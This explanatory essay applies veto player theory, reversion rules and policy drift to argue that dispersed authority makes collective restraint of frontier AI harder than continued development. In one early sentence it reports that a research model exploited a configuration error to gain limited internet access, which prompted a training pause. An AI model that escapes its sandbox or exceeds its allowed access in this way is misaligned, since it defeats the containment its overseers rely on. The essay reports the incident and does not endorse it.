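# Why one actor can continue AI development while restraint needs many to agree

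## The claim and the premises it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work. Several governments have authority over some of those companies, but nobody has authority over all of them. On this basis, people often argue that any one capable company or country can keep developing frontier AI by itself, while slowing it down seems to require many to agree, so spreading authority across many bodies may make slowing down harder.

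OpenAI gave a fairly clean example of the contrast in the fall of 2026, when it paused and resumed training of its most capable models on its own decision. It paused in September after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on October 1, according to the dates in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

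On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI cannot do this alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want shared rules because cautious labs fall behind without them. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

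Rivals had also disagreed in the preceding months. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said that its most capable models needed no pause, given the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rival labs. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought consensus might be difficult.

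### Individual and collective restraint

Restraint here means any deliberate slowing, limiting or halting of frontier AI development. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes individual from collective restraint in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Individual restraint is what one actor can do alone, and it takes two forms. An actor that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to spend time on safety without losing first place. An actor can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. Collective restraint involves several actors who slow down because of dealings among themselves or with an outside party, such as a regulator. OpenAI's 11-day pause was individual restraint, while the November proposal would be collective.

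Individual restraint is attractive because a cautious actor can do it without anyone else's agreement. But Carlsmith points out that an actor that slows down to use up its lead gains only as much time as it was ahead, and that if it drops out, the remaining actors still pose the same danger. These limits are the case for collective restraint, and how hard that is to achieve depends a good deal on who has authority over whom.

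In a polycentric system, several bodies hold authority independently and none commands the rest. Fifty AI companies would not form a polycentric system on the question of stopping if one regulator had the power to stop them all. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about restraint within one country because a national government can set rules for every company in its territory. No body has that authority over countries, so collective restraint among them has to come from agreement or from some states putting pressure on others.

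### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. They are followed by companies that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The gap between the two groups shows how soon someone else could catch up if a leader stopped.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored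 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

Earlier releases lagged too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. All these figures may understate the lag because, as Raschka points out, the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

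Many people can run an open-weight model that was at the frontier some months ago, but far fewer can build the next frontier model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterward.

### The five premises

The argument needs five premises:

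1. The more actors whose consent a change requires, the smaller the departure from the status quo.
2. The status quo for frontier AI is continued development.
3. Any capable actor can continue development alone.
4. Effective restraint needs nearly all of the capable actors.
5. Restraint must be renewed, while development, once done, stays done.

The conclusion is that dispersed authority structurally disfavors restraint.

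Premise 1 is about collective decisions in general. The status quo is the policy in force when the actors meet to decide, and it stays in force unless they agree to change it. Suppose that three governments must all consent to a limit on training. One would accept a halt of up to a year, another a halt of up to three months, and the third nothing beyond a duty to report large training runs. The reporting duty is all they can agree on. Adding a fourth government whose consent is also required might weaken that agreement but could not strengthen it, unless the new government offers the others something in return. Political scientists call an actor whose consent is required for a change a veto player.

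Premise 1 does not by itself favor AI development, because requiring many parties to consent protects whatever is already in place, which could just as well be a ban. Development has the advantage because of premise 2, which is that the labs go on training if nobody agrees on anything.

In premise 3 a lot hangs on the word "capable", which stands for having the chips, staff and money that a frontier training run takes. Among actors who have them, the most determined or the least worried one settles whether development goes on. (A related idea, the unilateralist's curse, concerns well-meaning actors who each judge for themselves whether to take a risky step.)

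Premise 4 has had prominent backing from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that sought the US government's help in building the tools for a slowdown, as reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers wrote of "intense competitive pressure" that keeps any one lab from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. OpenAI's safety rules had reflected similar reasoning more than a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

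Premise 4 rests on two reasons that people often confuse. The first is that an actor that stops alone loses customers, influence or military standing, so it will probably not stop, or not for long. Barnett applies this to states, arguing that one that slows by itself risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint of almost any kind implies that states can verify one another's compliance. The second is that even if an actor willingly accepts the loss, the world still faces whatever risk the remaining developers create. This second reason would hold even if subsidies compensated the actor that stops.

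Premise 5 is about time. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates five of them "almost impossible" to undo. Two of the five are technical advances: more efficient training algorithms, and new methods that need less computing power for training. The other three are building a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing such a model, and releasing AI models that act autonomously. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could hardly prove to other states that no copy survived, because the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

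Restraint is not permanent in this way, because a party can leave an agreement after a change of government, and a fixed rule weakens as techniques improve. Carlsmith considers a pause in which the leader stops and a rogue developer continues. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this kind of progress, though AI that does research could speed it up. His rate is also near the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the tenfold gap would close in about seven months. Whoever sets a cap on training compute would therefore have to keep lowering it and get consent each time.

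A toy calculation shows how premises 4 and 5 compound. Suppose five actors each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a one-year pause. The chance that all five agree is 0.9^5, or 59%. If they must agree again on the same terms for a second year, the chance of a two-year pause is 35%. Independence is an artificial assumption, because one government's refusal makes others more likely to refuse, and an acceptance can make others more likely to accept. But five actors who are each strongly inclined to agree can still fail to sustain a pause.

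"Structurally" in the conclusion means that the obstacle comes from how many actors must consent to restraint compared with how many must consent to development. If the premises hold, more restraint would be possible if the same people, with the same opinions, were under one authority. The conclusion is also comparative, so dispersed authority could disfavor restraint and still allow some of it.

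### Two claims that do not follow

Whether restraint is good is a separate question. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could accept all five premises and welcome the conclusion. People can also want the option of slowing down without wanting to use it now. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, for example, contains no call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed. Carlsmith, who favors serious work toward restraint, lists ways it could do more harm than good. It delays the benefits of safe AI, and it could give authoritarian states an advantage. He worries most that international restraint tends to concentrate power, because the body that enforces it may end up controlling the technology. A reader who shares that worry could agree that dispersed authority makes restraint harder and still prefer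 that authority stay dispersed.

The premises also hold for developers who aren't motivated by greed. There is plenty of self-interest in the industry, and Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November proposal itself, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and gave medical treatments, scientific discovery and defense against cyberattacks among their reasons. One may doubt their sincerity, but a developer who sincerely held those reasons would still keep building.

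Carlsmith describes a small model in which even a government that cares only about human survival can end up racing. Two countries could each build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. For this government, the chance of human extinction is 50% if its own country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, perhaps because the rival is less careful, and 10% if neither rushes. The government should rush if it is certain that its rival is rushing, since 50% is better than 60%, but hold back if it is confident that its rival will too, since rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

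Axios called the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter will join the hunt for a stag if he expects the others to, but will hunt hare alone if he doubts them. In that game, mutual restraint holds once both sides expect it, but doubt about the other side is enough to prevent it. Carlsmith adds a harder case, an actor who thinks the danger is imaginary. That actor would race whatever the others did, and would not want an agreement even if everyone else had signed.

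## Veto players and why they protect the status quo

An actor who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary can refuse to join an agreement, but the refusal stops the others only if they need its consent. Premise 1 is about the cases where they do. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory behind it in the 1990s. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) calls actors whose consent is needed veto players. They can be individuals, such as a president, or voting bodies, such as a parliament. In Greece, a parliamentary majority is enough to change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president.

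Institutional veto players, such as presidents and upper chambers, get their power from a constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts both kinds in three steps. First, he lists the institutions that have a constitutional veto. Then, where a stable coalition controls one of them, he replaces that institution with the coalition's parties. Finally, he removes any player whose policy position means its veto makes no difference. By this count, Britain has one veto player, and Germany has two or three, depending on whether the same parties control both chambers.

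### Three governments on a line

Tsebelis assumes that each player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The larger it is, the more changes are possible, and if it is empty, the status quo cannot change.

In a hypothetical example, AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a full halt). The status quo is 2, and three governments, whose ideal policies are 3, 6 and 8, must all consent to any change. Each accepts any policy at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is, so the government whose ideal is 3 accepts anything from 2 to 4. The table adds two governments that might also gain a veto.

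| Government's ideal | Policies it prefers to the status quo |
|---|---|
| 3 | between 2 and 4 |
| 6 | between 2 and 10 |
| 8 | above 2, up to the end of the scale |
| 5 (possible newcomer) | between 2 and 8 |
| 1 (possible newcomer) | between 0 and 2 |

The winset for the first three governments runs from 2 to 4. Two of them want much stricter limits, but the government at 3 would rather keep the status quo than go past 4.

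If the government at 5 also gets a veto, the winset still runs from 2 to 4. Tsebelis calls a veto player who stands between the others "absorbed", because the extra veto blocks nothing the others would all accept. On a line, a player between two others prefers a new policy to the old one whenever they both do. The rule also holds when the players decide several issues at once. A line drawn halfway between the status quo and a proposal, at right angles to the path that joins them, separates the players who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the status quo. If all the existing players are on the proposal's side, so is anyone who stands among them.

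The government at 1, by contrast, wants fewer limits than already exist, so no change would suit everyone and the winset is empty. Even a newcomer at 2.5, which favors slightly stricter limits than the current ones, would halve the winset, because it would accept nothing above 3.

Premise 1 therefore needs a correction, because requiring one more actor's consent may not narrow the winset at all. If an AI treaty already needs the consent of the least willing government, then on this model forty more willing governments could join the talks at no cost to the result. (The model ignores the time it takes to consult them.)

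Tsebelis argues that policy stability rises with the distance between veto players as well as with their number. With governments at 3, 6 and 8, no status quo between 3 and 8 can change, because any move would leave the government at 3 or the one at 8 worse off. Adding the government at 1 extends this range to between 1 and 8, so the status quo at 2 cannot change either.

The other is each player's internal cohesion. A parliament that decides by simple majority can form different majorities for different proposals, so it can accept some changes that a single person in its position would refuse. This matters only when more than one issue is at stake, because on a single issue an odd-numbered body behaves like its middle member. For two issues, Tsebelis shows that the parliament's winset fits inside a circle around the parliament's center with a radius of d + 2r, where d is the distance from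 the center to the status quo. The term r, which is zero for a single person, is the radius of the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves.

He illustrates this with Bill Clinton's health care plan. His diagram places the status quo between the House, the Senate and the president. If each were a single person, they could never have changed it. But because each chamber has many members, small changes remained possible after the ambitious plan failed.

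### Who makes the proposal and how many must agree

The winset contains every policy that could pass, but which one passes depends on who proposes. If the government at 3 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes its own ideal, and the other two accept because 3 is better for them than 2. If the government at 8 makes the offer, it proposes something just short of 4. Changing the proposer therefore moves the outcome by about one point on the scale. The difference would be greater if the winset were larger, and there would be none if it were empty.

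An actor who controls the agenda can sometimes bypass the other veto players. A president who can put a question directly to voters needs their approval but not the legislature's. This is risky because the president has to guess what voters want, as Charles de Gaulle found when he lost a referendum in 1969. A player can also lose a veto through a change of procedure. When French President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, the government put the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

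A qualified majority, such as two-thirds or four-fifths, falls between a simple majority and unanimity. Suppose five governments have their ideals at 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the status quo is again 2. If all five must agree, nothing can pass. If four are enough, they can leave out the government at 1 and agree on anything up to 4. If three are enough, the governments at 5, 6 and 8 can agree on anything up to 8. The same five governments can therefore produce no change, a small change or a very large one, depending on the voting rule.

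Tsebelis gives the example of what is now the European Union, whose member states made most decisions by unanimity until the mid-1980s. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting, and within five years the member states had adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market. This is some evidence that vetoes protect the status quo, though governments that agree to give up their vetoes probably also want more legislation.

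Under a qualified majority, by contrast, cohesion makes change easier. If the five governments stood at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, with the same middle member as before, four of them could agree on anything up to 7, rather than only up to 4. Absences make change harder when a rule requires a majority of all members. If a quarter of them stay away, a proposal needs votes from two-thirds of those present.

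### How well the theory has held up

Tsebelis (1999) ran an early test on labor law in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*. He used two legal databases to count significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991, and found 75. As he had expected, governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer.

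The effect was small, however. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, pointed out that the most divided governments passed only about one labor law fewer, on average, than single-party governments. He also found that the relationship was no longer statistically significant when four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, were excluded. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

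Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used much more data in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. From more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD, they recorded about 5,600 social, labor, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. They compared the number of reforms each year with the distance between the two outermost parties in government. Across all governments, they found no effect of this distance on the number of reforms.

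They did find one in minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves. In these coalitions, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance between the parties rose from its lowest value to its highest. In other coalitions, the count of veto players may be wrong. An oversized coalition can lose a party and still have a majority, while a minority government needs votes from opposition parties that the standard count leaves out. Tsebelis counts every governing party anyway, arguing that overriding a partner is politically damaging and that minority governments are usually in the center, where they can choose which parties to deal with.

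On this evidence, the theory works where each party's consent is really necessary, which is all premise 1 requires. There are two reasons to doubt that Angelova and colleagues just picked the one group in which the theory worked. Other scholars had already questioned how veto players were counted in the other types of government, and the effect in Tsebelis's own labor law data had also been significant only for minimal winning coalitions.

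Other tests have had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Tsebelis and Eric Chang of 19 rich countries from 1973 to 1990, which found fewer budget changes where veto players were further apart. They also cite Bernhard Boockmann, who studied whether 17 industrialized democracies ratified 52 International Labour Organization conventions and found no support for the theory. His study is closer than most to the case of an AI treaty, though it covers ratification within each country rather than bargaining between countries.

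In the United States, David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared control, which seems to count against the theory. Tsebelis replied that the filibuster lets 41 of 100 senators block most bills, so some support from the minority party is necessary in either case. William Howell and colleagues later found that divided control cuts the number of landmark laws by about 30%, has no substantial effect on laws in the next tier of importance, and is associated with more trivial laws. These differences are easy to miss when all laws are counted together.

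In a similar dispute about constitutions, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined 790 of them and found that formal amendment rules did not explain how often countries amended their constitutions. They thought a country's habits mattered more. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objected that their sample included dictatorships, where the written rules may mean little, and that they gave trivial amendments the same weight as important ones. He scored 94 democracies by adding up the majorities an amendment needs in each body that must approve it. Democracies with higher scores had fewer amendments (standardized coefficient −0.335, p = 0.0003). In a regression with one explanatory variable, that accounts for about 11% of the variation between countries.

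The low figure roughly fits Tsebelis's view that loose rules permit change without causing it. Countries with strict rules seldom amend their constitutions, while countries with loose rules may amend them often or hardly at all. Removing vetoes over AI policy would likewise make restraint possible, but someone would still have to want it.

### What the theory leaves out

Ganghof worries mainly that researchers can explain almost any outcome afterward if they are free to choose who counts as a veto player and what each one wants. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. The British government made concessions although it should have been able to do as it liked, and Bonoli explained them by dividing the government into several players. The labor law test has a related weakness. It measured what parties wanted mainly by placing them on a general left-right scale, and Ganghof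 suspects that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the scale and kept the theory.

What players want can also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that those with a single veto player cut theirs by more. Tsebelis pointed out that the left-wing governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts, although they did not generally favor lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof's explanation is that the American reform changed what finance ministers everywhere believed about the effects of tax rates. He argues that parties within each country then came to agree, so the number of vetoes stopped mattering. In the AI example, evidence that moved the government at 3 to 6 would stretch the winset from 4 to 10 without removing anyone's veto.

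Some players also reject small improvements. An opposition party may reject a policy it prefers to the status quo because voters would give the government the credit. Ganghof expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. Suppose that the government at 8 has a ratio of 0.6, perhaps because its voters would regard a weak AI treaty as a betrayal. Its ideal is 6 points from the status quo, so it accepts only policies within 3.6 points of its ideal and rejects anything below 4.4. The government at 3 rejects anything above 4. The talks fail even though all three governments want stricter limits than they have. A party with a ratio above one accepts some policies that it likes less than the status quo. Ganghof expects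 this in small coalition parties that will put up with minor losses to stay in office.

The most important assumption for international talks is that players cannot compensate each other for agreeing. Tsebelis also assumes that they give every issue equal weight. Ganghof observes that without these assumptions almost nothing general follows about veto players, since even a large number of them could agree easily if they cared about different things. The government at 1 might accept an AI policy of 4 in return for lower tariffs on its exports. Package deals like this can break a deadlock, but the model excludes them. The reluctant government could demand very large concessions, though, if it expects AI to determine which countries are rich and militarily strong.

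Courts and agencies can also change the status quo without the veto players' agreement. Suppose the players at 3, 6 and 8 are parties in one country, and an agency reinterprets an old law so that AI policy moves from 2 to 5. The parties cannot reverse this, because the party at 3 wants to move it down from 5 and the other two want to move it up. Tsebelis expects courts and agencies to have more freedom where there are many veto players. He cites the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights. He also cites the European Court of Justice, which pushed integration forward while the member states needed unanimity and became less active once they did not.

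A court that can strike down laws as unconstitutional is also a veto player, and Tsebelis may be too quick to assume that judges share the views of the politicians who appoint them. According to Ganghof, both the parties and the Constitutional Court in Germany believed in taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties had to consider budgets and elections and kept favoring unequal taxes, while the judges needed a legally defensible position. The court therefore became a crucial veto player on taxation.

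Countries can also abolish a veto. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden got rid of institutional veto players that Australia and Germany have kept. They find that a highly restrictive veto institution is more likely to lose its power unless its political makeup stays close to that of the other chamber.

### Which status quo the vetoes protect

Tsebelis does not regard policy stability as good or bad in itself. Whether people should want it depends on whether they like the status quo. He calls this a tautology and says he is surprised how often people ignore it.

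Research on deficits and inflation supports his argument. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players tend to keep running deficits of whatever size they already have. Italy, with a large debt, kept running large deficits, while Switzerland, with a small debt, kept running small ones. Some economists had argued instead that many veto players lead to larger deficits because each player defends its own spending. Daniel Treisman found a pattern similar to Franzese's for inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. In federal systems, which have more veto players, inflation stayed low in the rich countries and high in the developing ones.

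## What the status quo is in AI policy

When people say that the status quo in AI policy is continued development, as premise 2 does, they may mean the law in force, the level of capability that AI has reached, or the rate at which capability grows. A veto player can keep the law as it is, but that does not hold capability at its present level. If a legislature passes nothing for a year, the same statutes will apply to more powerful models by the end of it. The rate of growth can also change while the law stays the same, for instance if AI takes over more of the research.

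### What happens if nobody agrees

Elinor Ostrom (2005), a political economist who studied how groups govern shared resources, writes that every rule for joint decisions must also settle what happens if the group fails to agree. Under this default condition, or reversion rule, things may stay as they are, everyone may get nothing, or the decision may fall to chance or to an outside rule or authority.

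She describes experiments from 1979 in which David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott had committees divide up airport landing slots by unanimous vote. In one version, if a committee failed to agree, the current holders kept their slots. In another, the experimenters assigned the slots at random. In a third, they took slots from those who had the most and gave them to those with few or none. The committees always needed unanimity, but what they agreed on depended heavily on the default. An airline with many slots can turn down every offer if refusing lets it keep them all, but has to bargain if it would lose some by refusing.

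If international talks on AI fail, each country carries on as its own laws allow. The closest comparison is with talks whose failure lets airlines keep their existing airport slots. But an airline has no more slots after failed talks than before, whereas a country can go on to train more capable models.

Ostrom also notes that where no rule exists, people in legal systems that presume freedom may do anything physically possible, while other systems presume that most things are forbidden unless a rule permits them. Nobody had to pass a law allowing large training runs before companies could start them, so AI development was allowed by default, without anyone having decided that it should be.

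*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988), a study of federalism and European integration, observes that the consequence of failing to agree changes once governments have begun to decide jointly. Before they sign a founding agreement, failure leaves each of them free to act alone, so a government joins only if it expects to gain or if the others compensate it. Once they have a common policy and cannot easily leave, failure keeps that policy in force. If circumstances change, the policy may stop serving its original purpose, and under unanimity a single member that still likes it can block any repair. Talks on worldwide limits for frontier AI are at the founding stage, while legislatures that already have AI laws are at the later one, where doing nothing keeps an aging law in force.

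### How a rule weakens while its text stays the same

Political scientists call this kind of aging "policy drift." *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) defines it as a change in the operation or effect of a policy without a significant change in its structure. The paper's main example is a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation, and companies rushed to set up such plans. To keep the exemption, they then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy. The exemption kept obstructing the states' efforts to reduce the number of uninsured people.

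Hacker points out that private health coverage was shrinking when opponents defeated Bill Clinton's health care plan, so they also let Americans' protection decline. Drift can be accidental, but he thinks much of it is deliberate, because people who dislike a popular program can weaken it just by blocking updates.

A rule based on training compute could become outdated very quickly. Suppose a law applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a model trained with exactly that many can do something dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years the same capability takes 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with less than 4% of the compute that would bring it under the law.

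The threefold rate is the lowest in Barnett's range, which runs up to 60-fold. The table shows how many operations the same capability would take at different rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Legislators could try to solve this by writing a schedule of reductions into the law, but they would have to guess the rate. If they lowered the threshold threefold a year when it needed to fall 60-fold, it would be 8,000 times too high after three years.

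How long a fixed compute threshold remains useful depends on what the law is for. Developers who want the most capable model will probably use all the compute they can get, so the threshold still covers the frontier, and as training runs grow it covers more companies than lawmakers may have expected. But it misses later models that match earlier frontier abilities with too little compute to reach the threshold. An old threshold could therefore work for years in a law meant to keep watch on the leading developers, but not in one meant to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of unsupervised hands.

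Barnett adds that developers can make a model more capable by letting it run longer when it answers, which a limit on training compute does not address. He thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The regime he analyzes therefore restricts research as well as training, in order to slow progress. He expects governments would need something like it to restrain AI for more than a few months.

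Fixed numbers are especially prone to drift. Hacker expects drift where a policy leaves little discretion to the people who run it and the political system makes formal change difficult. Where officials have more discretion, they can redirect an old policy to new purposes, which he calls conversion. For example, a duty to take reasonable care would let courts and regulators demand more of developers as models improved, but it would also let them demand less.

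Drift doesn't necessarily go on forever, though. In the earlier example, with governments at 3, 6 and 8 and the law at 2, the winset ran from 2 to 4. If the law drifts until it has the effect of a law at 1, the government at 3 is worse off and would accept anything up to 5. The winset then runs from 1 to 5, which makes a larger reform possible. But if a government at 1 also has a veto, the drift has given it exactly what it wanted, and it will block any repair.

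Even when everyone would gain from a repair, they may not make one. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, argue that the need for "something to be done" increases the leverage the majority party gets from its power to make proposals. If the government at 8 could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could now get almost 5 instead of almost 4. They also argue that the minority party has an opportunity to obstruct for electoral gain.

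### Why legislators who disagree may still delegate

One way to deal with drift is to let an agency adjust the rule. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) explains why legislators who cannot agree on a policy might agree to delegate. In its two-period model, two legislators on opposite sides of the middle must both consent to any new statute. The outcome is the policy plus a shift in the world, which is zero in the first period and a fixed amount up or down, with equal probability, in the second. If only the legislature can act, the statute and the policy stay the same in both periods, but the outcome still moves. For this reason, the 2012 working version avoids the term "status quo" and treats statutes, policies and outcomes separately.

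In its numerical example, one legislator wants an outcome of 0 and the other wants 2. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. The existing statute produces 1.5 in the first period, and in the second a shift is equally likely to raise or lower that by 0.5. If they leave the statute alone, the legislator at 2 loses 0.25 in the first period and an average of 0.5 in the second, when the outcome is either 2 or 1, for a total of 0.75. If they instead give full discretion to an agency that wants 1.4, the agency offsets the shift and keeps the outcome at 1.4 in both periods. The legislator at 2 then loses 0.36 twice, or 0.72, and the legislator at 0 loses 3.92 rather than 4.75. Both legislators accept any agency whose ideal lies between about 1.39 and 1.54.

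The legislators could promise to adjust the statute themselves, but they would not keep the promise. If the outcome rises to 2, the legislator who wants 2 has no reason to help bring it back down. An agency can make the adjustments because the two vetoes that blocked the legislature also stop either legislator from later taking away the agency's power.

When a statute can limit an agency's choices, the legislator who writes the bill has a reason to use those limits to pull outcomes toward their own ideal. The agency then cannot offset every shift. Callander and Krehbiel find that outcomes therefore fluctuate more than necessary for everyone, and that legislators will set such limits even when they could all have agreed to give the agency full discretion.

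The two-way shift fits AI badly, because a fixed threshold predictably covers less as compute needs fall. Suppose that the scale measures strictness and the outcome is certain to fall from 1.5 to 1 in the second period. By the same calculation, the legislators could still agree to delegate, but only to an agency between about 1.21 and 1.27, which is laxer than the present rule. The legislator at 0 expects to gain from waiting and wants something in return for giving that up. Delegation is therefore a partial remedy for drift in AI rules, and supporters of restraint will probably have to accept a less strict rule at the start. They would get better terms if they arranged it before the direction of drift became obvious.

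### The same governments with a restrictive default

Now suppose that the law already requires official approval before anyone trains or releases a frontier model, and that this puts the status quo at 9. Of the same three governments, the one at 3 would accept any policy from 0 to 9, the one at 6 any policy from 3 to 9, and the one at 8 only policies from 7 to 9. The winset is therefore 7 to 9.

The same governments, with the same opinions and vetoes, could agree on nothing stricter than 4 when the law was at 2, but can agree on nothing looser than 7 when it is at 9. The effect of an extra veto also depends on the current law. Giving one to a government at 1 made every change impossible when the law was at 2, but makes no difference when the law is at 9, because that government would accept almost any relaxation. With the law at 9, a new veto for a government at 10 would block any relaxation.

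Premise 2 therefore describes the current rules, and it could become false if they change. Ostrom mentions a case where several vetoes clearly protect restraint. Nobody can physically launch an intercontinental missile unless more than one person is present and all of them agree, so any one of them can prevent a launch.

The choice of default is also what separates three common proposals for regulating AI.

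| Type of rule | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the regulator before training or release | The developer goes ahead |
| Liability | Pay for harm if a court holds it responsible | The developer goes ahead, and victims can sue later |
| Licensing | Get approval before training or release | The developer has to wait |

If a government cuts the regulator's staff, developers who must notify it face less scrutiny, while developers who need a license wait longer. The effect of liability depends less on the regulator than on what developers expect from courts. Liability may make developers more careful, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to the largest harms.

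These rules can work differently from what their names suggest. A licensing law works much like notification if it grants the license automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, and a notification law works like licensing if the developer must wait for the regulator to reply. Optional enforcement can also undo the default. In Ostrom's simple game about theft, a judge must make thieves return what they took. If the judge were only allowed to do so, a household related to the judge might steal anyway. A well-connected AI company could likewise decide to train without a license because it expects the regulator not to act.

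Drift can also weaken licensing. If only models trained with more than 10^26 operations need a license, the models in the earlier example that need less compute are exempt. A licensing law requires developers to get approval before releasing new models in the country that adopts it, but unless the law also covers research, they can keep finding ways to train with less compute.

### Who can change the default

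On the simple model, a restrictive default has to get past the existing vetoes first. With the law at 2, the government at 3 will not agree to move it to 9. Reversing the default therefore helps supporters of restraint only after the reversal has passed. This is the main reason to take premise 2 seriously, even though premise 2 would be false under a different law.

Building a restrictive default is also harder than leaving a permissive one alone. Even in Ostrom's simplified version, a society where people may keep whatever they can grab must change seven rules to establish basic property rights. These include who can be a judge, what the judge must do and who has to agree to an exchange. A licensing system similarly needs an office, a definition of who must apply, a procedure for decisions and penalties for those who ignore it, while developers can continue without any of these.

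Still, governments can bargain over the default separately from how strict a policy is. A licensing office that approved nearly every application would restrict developers very little at first. The government at 3 might accept such an office, although it would want to know who would run it and how easily a successor could make it stricter. Some bills now before the US Congress would require approval of this kind. Legislators can also agree on a rule that takes effect later, as the European Union did with the staggered dates in its AI Act. The restrictions then take effect on schedule unless opponents assemble the votes to delay them.

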